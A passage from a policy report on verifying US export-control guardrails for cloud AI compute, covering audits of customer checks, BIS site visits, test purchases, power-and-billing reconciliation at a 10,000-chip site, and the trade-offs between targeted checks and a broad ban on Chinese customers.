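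Businesses object to the cost and to the loss of confidentiality. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called customer checks expensive, hard on small businesses and "ineffective at reducing abuse" at scale. Microsoft asked the Commerce Department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Both were responding to a rule about cyber abuse that covered every foreign customer. Their criticism applies less to a report that a provider sends only after two checks, because the provider already has most of the information.

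If a report on a training run leaked, competitors could learn the company's plans. A report on a suspected military customer can be much shorter, and it doesn't need to describe the model unless the model is the reason for suspicion. The law could also exempt reports from public-records requests and punish officials who leak them.

Foreign customers may still distrust the arrangement. Allison and Triolo recall that the CLOUD Act of 2018, which made it easier for US courts to reach data on overseas servers, caused a backlash in France. They warn that European privacy activists could use cloud reporting to challenge the legal basis for moving data between Europe and the United States. Restricting the reports to suspected military and intelligence work for named countries would partly address this concern. Publishing yearly counts of all reports and of those about customers in allied countries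 would let Europeans see whether the government was keeping to the restriction.

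## How outsiders could check the guardrails

A provider can write a convincing description of every guardrail covered so far without running any of them properly. An outsider, such as a BIS officer or an independent auditor, therefore has to check whether each guardrail exists, operates as described, and stops the prohibited use.

A provider can prove that it has a system for screening customers' names against US government lists by producing the written procedure and the software. It can use its logs to show that the software checked every new account and repeated the check each day. But a missile maker might still have rented chips through a shell company set up last month, which wouldn't be on any list. The table shows which questions each kind of check can answer.

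| Check | Who could do it | Does it exist? | Does it operate as described? | Does it stop the prohibited use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading policies and contracts | Anyone the provider allows to see them | Yes | No | No |
| Auditing a sample of records | An independent auditor | Yes | Yes | Only for the cases in the sample |
| Visiting the site | BIS or an auditor | Yes, for physical measures | Yes, for physical measures | Rarely, because the users are elsewhere |
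| Making test purchases | An authorised tester | Partly | Yes | Yes, for the disguises tested |
| Reconciling chips, power, bills and customers | An auditor with access to all four | No | Yes | Only for users missing from the books |
| Collecting signed evidence from chips | Anyone who can check the signatures | Yes, for technical measures | Yes, for technical measures | No |

### Policies, records and who pays the auditor

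Outsiders can easily read a provider's policies and standard contracts, which can reveal gaps such as the lack of a rule on resellers. They should also ask for the largest customers' signed contracts, because a special deal like the one reported for Project Nimbus can override the public terms.

An audit compares the paperwork with what staff and software did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that could be ready in about a year for checking compliance with chip export rules. In one, auditors review whether a company checked its customers properly. In another, they examine how much computing capacity a cloud provider gave each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate both as moderately effective, based on their own judgement rather than trials.

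An auditor of customer checks should choose the accounts, repeat each check from the original documents without seeing the provider's conclusion, and compare the results. Random samples are a poor way to find military customers, though they do measure how careful a provider is. If 20 of a provider's 100,000 customers have links to a foreign military, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 300 files has only about a 6% chance of including any. The auditor should therefore add files from the riskiest groups, such as customers who rent AI chips through resellers.

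An auditor whom the provider chooses and pays has a reason to overlook problems. BIS faced a similar problem in January 2026, when it required independent laboratories to test the performance of chips before export to China. Each laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, hold no stake in any party to the sale, and gain nothing from the export except its fee. The laboratory picks the chips to test, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. These rules are sensible, but the exporter still chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it, so a strict laboratory could lose business.

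An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat points to a better arrangement. Esther Duflo and other economists assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were much less likely than ordinary ones to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit. BIS could likewise collect a fee from cloud providers and assign the auditors itself. Avellar and Grunewald note that no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet, so BIS would have to create one first.

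US law already requires audits in a related field, under the Justice Department's (2024) rule restricting transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to countries such as China. Paul Hastings' *The Approaching Audit and Certification Deadlines Under the Bulk Data Transfer Rule* explains that the audit supports a certification the company must make every year. But the company hands over the certification only if the department asks, so an outsider may never read it. A cloud rule would work better if the auditor sent its findings directly to BIS.

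A provider can legally show private auditors account records that it can't volunteer to a government agency such as BIS. But if BIS assigned the auditors, a customer could argue that they were acting for the government, so providers should get customers' consent to audits in advance.

### BIS's visits and what they have found

BIS's main tool for checking on exported goods is the end-use check, in which a US official visits the foreign recipient to confirm that it has the goods and is using them as declared. Specialists choose which shipments to check, officers make the visits, and a supervisor rates each check "favourable" if everything was in order, "unfavourable" if there were signs of a violation, or "unverified" if the officer couldn't complete the check.

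The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment. Officers stationed abroad made about 88% of the checks. According to a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, there were 11 of these officers in 2025, which means each made roughly 150 checks, or three a week. Their checks cover goods from firearms to machine tools, as well as chips.

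*ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out GPUs. Visiting each once a year would take about a ninth of BIS's end-use checks, even if each company had only one site. Some of the companies are American, and the checks cover foreign recipients, so the programme doesn't cover a data centre in Virginia.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) provides the best evidence on the quality of the checks. It covers checks relating to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Of 676 checks, BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. The auditors examined 157 of these in detail and found that 111 lacked supporting records in BIS's case system. Staff later produced documents for 79 of the 111, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the officer's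 trip report. The 157 included every unfavourable or unverified check but only 25 favourable ones, so the share with missing records may differ for BIS's checks as a whole.

BIS was also slow to follow up. When BIS can't verify a company, its staff are supposed to put it on an internal watch list within days. They added only 26 of the 94 promptly and never added 15. The longest delay was 706 days.

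Specialists used different methods to pick shipments to check, and most of those interviewed didn't know about or use BIS's main targeting guidelines. This is a more serious problem than BIS checking less than 1% of exported items, which the auditors also criticised. That criticism is weak because, as BIS replied, most US exports are outside its authority or pose little risk, such as farm produce.

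BIS replied that almost 20% of the checks had a result other than favourable, and that this demonstrated their effectiveness. The figure is good evidence that the checks find problems, but it can't show what share of violations they catch, because nobody knows how many diverted shipments BIS never selected. The State Department's programme for arms exports has the same limitation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reports that more than a third of the programme's cases were unfavourable in 2024, and the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* puts the share at under a third in 2025. The share could have fallen because buyers behaved better or because officials picked cases that were less suspicious.

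The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is getting more money. Its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) estimated $239 million for its defence-related work, about double the 2024 amount, and the administration has asked for $450 million for the whole bureau in 2027. Avellar and Grunewald don't expect even that to close the gap. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but that the bureau has no long-term plan for how many staff it needs. BIS also rejected the inspector general's recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would encourage officers to rush.

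### How a site visit can go wrong

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved filling a site with non-working replicas with genuine-looking labels and serial numbers. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

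An inspector can detect replica servers by switching servers on and having their chips sign a random number, which a replica can't do. The inspector should also choose which servers to test. If 13 of a site's 1,250 servers were replicas, an inspector who tested 60 at random would miss all 13 about half the time. The inspector would need to test about 260 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

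Some governments don't let inspectors in. GAO's *Export Controls* reported in 2004 that China limited US access to facilities that had received dual-use goods, and that a bad inspection result had little effect on later licences. A live video tour is cheaper than a visit and may be easier for a foreign site to accept. Avellar and Grunewald recommend making unscripted requests during the tour, such as asking the operator to hold up a code or open a particular rack, because the operator could otherwise substitute a recorded or AI-generated video.

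Inspectors can also look in the wrong places. In the late 1980s, nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme. A cloud provider could similarly have an undeclared data centre or a second customer list.

Inspectors can learn little about a remote customer from a location check or even a perfect site visit. To learn who is using the chips, they also need the operator's accounts and customer files.

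### Test purchases

In a test purchase, the checker poses as a customer that the provider ought to refuse. Unlike the other methods, this lets the checker know for certain what the right decision is.

Researchers have used the method on a large scale in finance. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking to set up shell companies. International rules require such firms to identify their customers. In 48% of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they did not ask for any.

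*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), which tested 1,639 firms, also found that those in OECD countries complied less often than those elsewhere, contradicting the assumption that firms in rich countries are stricter. Banks have stronger duties than firms that sell shell companies, but ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that many also accepted customers who looked risky.

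US auditors have tried the same thing with sensitive equipment. In 2009, GAO used invented people, a bogus company and rented mailboxes to buy dual-use and military items from American suppliers. In 2017, it invented a police agency with a website that cited a nonexistent law. Government Executive's *Pentagon Logistics Agency Transferred Sensitive Military Surplus to GAO Sleeper Purchasers* (2017) reports that the Pentagon's logistics agency gave the fake police 100 controlled items worth $1.2 million, including night-vision equipment.

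Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of cloud providers, and these results can't tell us how many would fail one. They do show that organisations with a written duty to check their customers often don't. A test of a cloud provider could work like this:

1. BIS authorises the test in writing and tells one or two senior people at the provider. Otherwise the tester might break the law by using false documents.
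2. The tester creates pairs of companies with the same size, country and order. Only one of each pair has a link to a weapons maker, which a careful analyst could find.
3. Some of the risky companies apply directly and others go through a reseller. Some use a nominee, a person who signs as director on behalf of the real owner. World Bank's *Signatures for Sale* (2022), which also draws on thousands of test approaches, describes how nominees hide the people in control of shell companies.
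4. If the provider accepts a risky company, the tester runs a harmless job that doesn't match the declared purpose. The tester then sends in a warning about the company and measures how long the provider takes to suspend it.

Without the pairs, a provider could get a perfect score by refusing everyone from China. If it refuses the risky company and accepts its twin, it has detected the military link.

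A small test can only roughly measure how often a provider refuses risky companies. If a provider refuses 18 of 20, its true refusal rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If it refuses 90 of 100, the range is 82% to 95%. Running a hundred tests on one provider would be expensive, because each fictitious company needs papers, a bank account and a believable history. BIS could pool results from many small providers and save the larger tests for Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

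Testers should also repeat the exercise. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) combined repeated test approaches to firms with a record of changes in countries' rules, to see whether stricter rules changed firms' behaviour. BIS could run the same test before and after it finalizes the remote access rule.

The main weakness is that a test covers only the disguises the tester thought of. A foreign intelligence service has years of practice at building front companies and may be better at it than the auditors. A low refusal rate is therefore stronger evidence that the guardrails fail than a high rate is that they work.

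### Reconciling the books of a 10,000-chip site

An operator could leave a prohibited customer out of its records entirely. An auditor can look for this by checking whether the number of chips, the electricity they use, the invoices and the customer list are consistent with one another.

Suppose a foreign site has 10,000 H200s in 1,250 servers. In 30 days the chips provide 7,200,000 chip-hours, and the operator has to account for all of them. Assume that a chip and its share of the server draw an average of 0.9 kilowatts when the chip is busy and 0.3 when it is idle, excluding cooling.

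| Declared use | Average number of chips | Chip-hours | Expected power (kW) | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented directly to customers | 6,000 | 4,320,000 | 5,400 | Invoices, payments, customer files |
| Rented through resellers | 2,000 | 1,440,000 | 1,800 | Invoices, resellers' lists of final users |
| The operator's own work | 500 | 360,000 | 450 | Internal project records |
| Switched on but idle | 1,200 | 864,000 | 360 | Management software |
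| Out of service | 300 | 216,000 | 0 | Repair records |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,200,000 | 8,010 | Shipping records, electricity meter |

The auditor should get each total from a different source, because an operator that supplies all the figures can make them agree. The chip count could come from the manufacturer's shipping records and a physical inspection, the electricity from the power company, and the payments from the bank. BIS's export records would help, though Avellar and Grunewald point out that the records show how many chips a site has received over time, not how many are there now.

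Now suppose the operator is secretly renting out some chips that it lists as idle. Each one adds 0.6 kilowatts to the site's power. The auditor notices only if the extra power is larger than the uncertainty in the calculation, which has two sources:

- The meter is accurate to within 1%, or about 80 kilowatts.
- The auditor can estimate how hard the declared users worked their chips only to within 5%, or about 380 kilowatts.

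If the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 390 kilowatts. At 0.6 kilowatts per chip, that is enough to power 650 chips. The operator could hide 6.5% of the site's chips, or about 80 eight-chip servers, without the total looking wrong. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 10,300,000, so a hidden Chinese customer could have almost as much computing power as the remote access rule allows without a licence.

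A more accurate main meter would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 5%. Separate readings for each server would help a great deal, because the auditor could check each of the 150 supposedly idle servers. An idle server should draw about 2.4 kilowatts and a busy one 7.2, so a single secret rental would stand out. The readings need to be hourly, because the 37-hour fine-tuning job described earlier would raise a server's monthly average only from 2.4 to about 2.65 kilowatts.

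The auditor should also question the 300 chips listed as out of service. Avellar and Grunewald cite a US supercomputing centre that had to replace about 0.45% of its Nvidia chips each year, which would be 45 a year at this site. One fault can disable all eight chips in a server, and some repairs take weeks, but 300 at any one time is still a lot. The auditor could visit those servers to check whether they are really off.

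The example counts chip-hours rather than operations because operations are harder to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that there is no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation from physical measurements. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory, so they can perform more operations than the operator declares. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an operator declares a training run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could blame repeated calculations for a gap that had a different cause.

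Reconciliation can fail in two ways even when the measurements are good. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer can divide its computing among several providers, and each provider's books would still balance. The books would also balance if a missile laboratory rented through a front company that paid its bills. The laboratory's eight-chip server would be 0.08% of the site and properly invoiced to a customer that exists. The auditor would also have to make a fresh check of who the customers are.

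### Signed evidence from the chips

Signed receipts from the chips could replace some of this investigation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie and colleagues, proposes that chips issue these receipts for the jobs they run. An auditor could add them up to account for all of a chip's time in a month without seeing the customer's data. The receipts might also prove that a hosted model ran with a particular safeguard against military use switched on.

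The proposal includes receipts showing what a group of chips did not do. For example, an operator could prove that its chips ran only simulations and no AI work in a certain month. That would be useful under an agreement to limit AI training, but it would not rule out military work, because the simulations could be of missiles. The auditor would also need an independent list of the chips, because undeclared chips produce no receipts and the auditor would not know any were missing.

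### Estimating what nobody found

A provider that reports suspending no military customers last year may have excellent customer checks or very poor ones, because military users who go undetected don't appear in its records as military. BIS has long had similar trouble measuring how well its own work succeeds. GAO reported in 2006 that BIS had not systematically evaluated its controls on dual-use goods, and 20 years later the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS still had no real ability to measure how much end-use checks improve compliance.

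Test purchases are one way to check the guardrails. Another is to compare two separate searches of the same customers to estimate how many military-linked ones both missed. Suppose a provider's analysts find 12 customers with military links, US intelligence agencies find 10, and six are on both lists. The analysts found six of the agencies' 10, or 60%, so their own 12 are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 20. Together the searches found 16, leaving about four that nobody found. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

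The estimate is reliable only if the two searches are independent. If both tend to find careless customers who appear in Chinese tender records, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. The government could compare the two lists without giving the provider the agencies' list, but it would need a lawful way to get the provider's list.

BIS could also check the guardrails against cases that come to light by other means. When a journalist finds a military laboratory's rental contract, BIS could ask the provider whether it had flagged the account and, if not, which check the customer passed. The contracts at Northwestern Polytechnical University would be a good place to start, if anyone can establish whose machines the resellers were using.

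### What to measure

Government targets often count activity. *Protect U.S. Critical and Emerging Technology*, a page on BIS's performance goals, set targets to contact at least 2,500 companies, governments and others, raise the number of enforcement outcomes by 15%, and make more end-use checks. An agency can meet all of these without stopping any military users. A cloud provider could likewise meet a target for the number of customers screened without stopping any.

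These indicators are closer to what an outsider wants to know:

| Indicator | How to calculate it | How a provider could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Risky test accounts refused | Share refused, shown beside the share of their honest twins refused | Learning to recognise the testers |
| Time to suspension | Hours from a credible warning to loss of access, giving the median and the slowest case | Starting the clock only when an investigation opens |
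| Capacity with a verified final user | Chip-hours of users whose identity an outsider has confirmed, divided by all rented chip-hours | Accepting resellers' lists without testing them |
| Unexplained capacity | The largest number of chips that could be in secret use, given the measurement errors | Offering only monthly totals |
| Agreement with repeat checks | Share of sampled customers for whom the auditor reaches the provider's conclusion | Choosing the files for the auditor |
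| Known cases flagged in advance | Share of military users exposed by others that the provider had already flagged | Flagging very large numbers of customers |

In the 10,000-chip example, suppose the auditor confirms the identity of all the direct customers, but the resellers can name and document the users of only 1,500 of their 2,000 chips. Then 7,500 of the 8,000 rented chips, or 94%, have a verified final user. The remaining 500 chips are enough to fill more than 60 eight-chip servers. For small military jobs, the number of chips with an unknown user is more informative than the percentage.

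BIS should compare the time a provider takes to suspend an account with the length of short jobs, such as the 37-hour one, rather than with the 50 days Microsoft took with Unit 8200. A reasonable target would be to freeze the account within a day of a credible warning.

BIS would have to decide how much of the test results to publish. If it announced that a named provider refused only 60% of risky test accounts, the provider would have a strong reason to improve, but military buyers would learn where to apply. BIS could instead tell each provider its score privately, publish the average and the range, and name a provider only after it had fixed the weakness or lost the right to receive more chips.

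## Targeted guardrails or a broad ban, and where refused customers go

Even a provider that does well in test purchases will miss some military customers. The US government could accept those misses while providers improve their checks, or it could make providers refuse large-scale computing to every company based in a country of concern. People who favour broad refusal argue that a provider can't reliably detect a military purpose and shouldn't try to guess. People who favour targeted guardrails would let providers keep civilian customers, because a provider can monitor a rented chip and cut off access to it, while a seller loses control of a chip once the buyer has it.

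### CSET's two goals

In 2023 CSET's analysts distinguished two goals that people often confuse. Goal 1 was to control any cloud service that gives a user in China access to an advanced chip. Goal 2 was to stop US providers from providing any computing, even on older chips, to China's military, security and intelligence services. Goal 2 therefore covers far fewer customers but more hardware. The remote access rule matches neither, as three examples show.

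| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider must find out | Where the user is | Whom the work is for | Who owns the customer, and how much computing it gets |
| A German carmaker's Shanghai office renting 1,000 H200s in Malaysia | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A Beijing company's Singapore office renting the same chips for a chatbot | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
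| A Chinese missile laboratory renting eight H200s | Covered | Covered | Not covered, because the order is too small |

CSET advised against broad controls at the time because they did not look feasible and might do harm. The difficulty was partly legal, because CSET thought BIS could regulate cloud services only through its control on US persons, so a French provider in Indonesia could avoid the control by keeping Americans out of the sale. The remote access rule avoids this problem by controlling the chips. A French provider that wants more Nvidia chips for a large Chinese customer now needs a licence, even if no Americans are involved in the sale.

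Goal 2 also has a diplomatic problem. Allies may disagree with the US government about which Chinese companies are complicit in military or security work, so the French government might see no problem with a customer that Microsoft refuses. A rule based on where a company is headquartered leaves less room for disagreement.

### The case for renting to civilian customers

Heim and Egan made the fullest case for targeted guardrails in their advice to BIS, which Heim wrote while at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They argued that a few chips sold to a Chinese company pose no great danger in themselves, but the buyer can pass them on, and someone can combine them into a military cluster. A provider that rents out the same chips can keep checking who uses them, meter the use and switch them off.

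They would have left Chinese customers alone for the time being, except for organisations on the Entity List. If a new generation of AI models proved dangerous, the US could quickly cut off a whole country. They warned that a blanket ban would reduce US providers' market share, encourage China to develop its own technology, and send customers to countries with fewer rules. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says of US AI exports in general that cloud services run by US companies are typically more secure than sales of hardware alone.

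The best reply is that switching off a chip stops only future work. A model that a customer has already trained and downloaded keeps working after the provider closes the account. Waiting for proof of danger would therefore let customers download some dangerous models. Heim and Egan also expected US officials to see the danger first, because the 2023 executive order, since revoked, required American developers to report their safety tests.

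Their claim that a provider can control how a customer uses a chip is also weaker than it looks. They support it by showing that providers can see how much computing a customer does, which is little help in identifying a military purpose.

Still, their comparison of renting with selling points to an inconsistency in current US policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that selling H200s to China gives it high-end chips it would not otherwise have. BIS may now license a Chinese company to buy these chips while restricting large rentals of the same chips in Malaysia. Renting is the safer option if the worry is military use, because a US provider can switch off a rented chip but has no control over one that has been sold.

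### The case for refusing them

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative Moolenaar welcomed the remote access rule and said that the most advanced US chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

One argument for a broad ban comes from CSET's own analysis. If it is nearly impossible to show that any Chinese company is purely commercial, a provider that serves Chinese companies will sometimes serve the military without knowing it.

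A better argument is that the military may not need to rent anything, because it can use a good model a civilian lab has trained. Limiting the lab's computing power would delay the model for all its users, including the military.

Chinese laboratories do expect delays. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with two of them:

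- Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that to become a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely.
- Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The new restrictions could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The rule isn't the only cause. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because US companies had got better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, likewise blames both chip controls and the distillation crackdown for a gap that could reach nine months. These are forecasts made within days of the rule taking effect, and a laboratory that wants a licence has some reason to exaggerate the damage.

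A broad ban does much less to stop the small jobs described earlier, which need only eight chips. BIS could lower the threshold to one chip, but providers would still have to recognise a Chinese customer behind a Singapore shell company. Under a broad ban, providers have to establish who owns the customer instead of what the work is for. That is easier, but a front company can lie about both.

### Other providers, at home and abroad

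A large Chinese customer gains little by moving from a US provider in Malaysia to a Malaysian one, because the rule applies to the chips regardless of which provider runs them. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia has added its own limit, a 51% non-Chinese quota for its overseas cloud partners. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and Stan lists import restrictions among the possible penalties.

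Host governments seem to be taking this seriously. On 24 November the US put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry then had data centre operators told not to host or serve any of the seven.

A large customer that is refused may find it easiest to rent chips in the United States, where the rule sets no threshold. But a provider would have to want the business, and Congress may soon close this route. A military laboratory that needs only eight chips has far more choice. If Amazon turns it away, it can try any of the 200 or so companies that rent out GPUs, so targeted guardrails depend on small providers as much as large ones.

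### Chinese clouds and Huawei chips

Rented foreign chips make up 23% of China's computing in 2026 and could reach 32% by 2027, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited in Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report that relays the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If both estimates measure the same thing, China has the equivalent of about 4.3 million H100s in total, of which 3.3 million are not rented abroad. The growth forecasts are probably unreliable now that the rule is in force.

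China can't quickly replace the AI chips it rents. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate combines the site's power capacity, judged from satellite images of its cooling equipment, with the chips it probably held, judged from Huawei's sales. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

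Cottier and Bye also estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March. They rate a 910C at 0.76 of an H100, so those chips equal about 690,000 H100s, which is less computing power than China is thought to rent abroad. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

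Garcia Herrero is more pessimistic about the chips themselves, estimating that Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT performs 55% to 75% below the H100. That is hard to reconcile with the rating for the older 910C, and the two estimates probably use different measures of performance.

These shortages matter to Moonshot, but they hardly affect an intelligence service fine-tuning a model on intercepted messages. Cottier and Bye rate 11 Ascend 910Cs as equal to eight H100s. Horinger alone could run about 10,000 jobs of that size at once. Northwestern Polytechnical University still rented H200s in January 2026, which suggests that military researchers prefer Nvidia's chips, perhaps because their software already runs on them. Refusing such a customer delays and inconveniences it, but probably doesn't stop the work.

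### Smuggled chips and open models

A refused customer can also buy chips illegally. Kondi describes shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of one importer that brought in $4.6 billion of chips. Demand seems to be growing. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, had surged to $2.8 million by early November. Smuggling is the worst outcome for the US because no provider can meter a smuggled chip or switch it off. But it takes money and contacts, so some customers will give up.

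Others can do without large-scale computing by starting from a model someone else has trained. In Welch's article, Jordan Schneider asked in January 2024 how much it mattered to limit Chinese training runs if Chinese firms could download good Western models. By late 2026, Chinese models were also spreading abroad. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps them spread.

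Running even a large model takes little hardware. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of Z.AI's GLM-5.4, takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. One server with eight H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold it. Restrictions on training may delay the next model, but they don't stop people from running models they have already downloaded.

### Who pays for a broad restriction

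Most of the published estimates concern Southeast Asia. Malaysia's investment agency says data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of the national total. That figure covers the whole sector, much of which has nothing to do with Chinese customers, so it is not a forecast of losses.

An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The manager also said that operators sometimes reserve far more electricity than they have customers for, to lock in the price, so some of that capacity might never have been built anyway.

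Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China. Her upper bound of 63% assumes that every unidentified tenant is Chinese. She also counts $48 billion in syndicated loans to data centres in the region since 2023, and local banks are the largest known lenders. Only $3.6 billion of that is clearly tied to projects that depend mainly on Chinese owners and tenants, though she warns that the data are scarce.

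Rental prices are an early signal, and so far they have fallen fairly modestly. A Liquid Compute index quoted in the Business Times put a B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November, a fall of 7%. The company's chief executive says Asian data centres are trying to sell their capacity to American customers (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). If the data centres succeed, host countries will lose less than they fear.

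US cloud companies have complained about the burden of customer checks, but they don't appear to have published an estimate of what a broad ban would cost them. CSET expected them to bear a disproportionate share of compliance costs, and Heim and Egan expected them to lose customers to foreign rivals. The November rule has made both predictions less likely to hold, because it covers those rivals and exempts US companies from some of the licences. A ban that also covered data centres in the United States would cost US companies more, because they would lose ByteDance's business there.

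A broad restriction may also be less durable, because Washington could much more easily justify trading away a rule that affects every Chinese company than a ban on serving missile laboratories. Garcia Herrero notes that the trade truce between the US and China ends on 10 January and that China can still threaten to withhold rare earths. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* considers a middle path more likely than either a transactional approach to China or strict enforcement of controls on chips and computing.

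### What monitoring has revealed so far

Tim Fist argued in Welch's article that where foreign clouds can replace American ones, the US may do better to keep the customers so that it can still observe them and have leverage over them. If he is right, a provider that refuses a Chinese company gives up information as well as revenue.

There is little public evidence so far that providers can catch these customers by monitoring their machines. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, rented access to A100s through third parties. Newspapers uncovered the rentals by INF Tech and Tencent, and tender records revealed those at Northwestern Polytechnical. The *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix, one of the companies blacklisted with Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba. No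 provider is known to have found any of these cases through monitoring. The clearest success, OpenAI's discovery of the social media surveillance tool, involved a managed service, where OpenAI could read the requests.

The government doesn't seem to have had good information either. The review of overseas rentals that Stanciuc reported was still under way more than two and a half years after Fist made his argument.

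This has reasonable explanations. Intelligence agencies would keep their successes secret, and the Stored Communications Act stops providers from volunteering account records. The Commerce Department never finished its rule on identifying customers, so nobody has tried the kind of monitoring Heim and Egan proposed, and the visibility argument remains largely untested.

It also applies to some rentals much more than others. When an Indonesian telecoms company rents chips to a Shanghai start-up, no US provider sees the customer, so the US gives up very little by restricting the deal. A US provider renting out chips in Virginia, by contrast, holds records that US courts can order it to hand over. But Fist himself warned that a rich customer can fake its identity and set up shell companies, so even those records may identify the wrong people.

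A licence requirement gives up less than a ban. To serve a large Chinese customer lawfully, someone has to tell BIS about the deal, and BIS can ask who will use the chips and attach conditions before approving the deal. BIS could extend this requirement to large rentals in the United States if Congress gives it the authority. For orders too small to need a licence, refusing every Chinese customer would mostly send military users to Chinese clouds, where US providers couldn't see them. On these small orders, providers would do better to check who funds the work and who receives the results, provided the law lets them report what they find.
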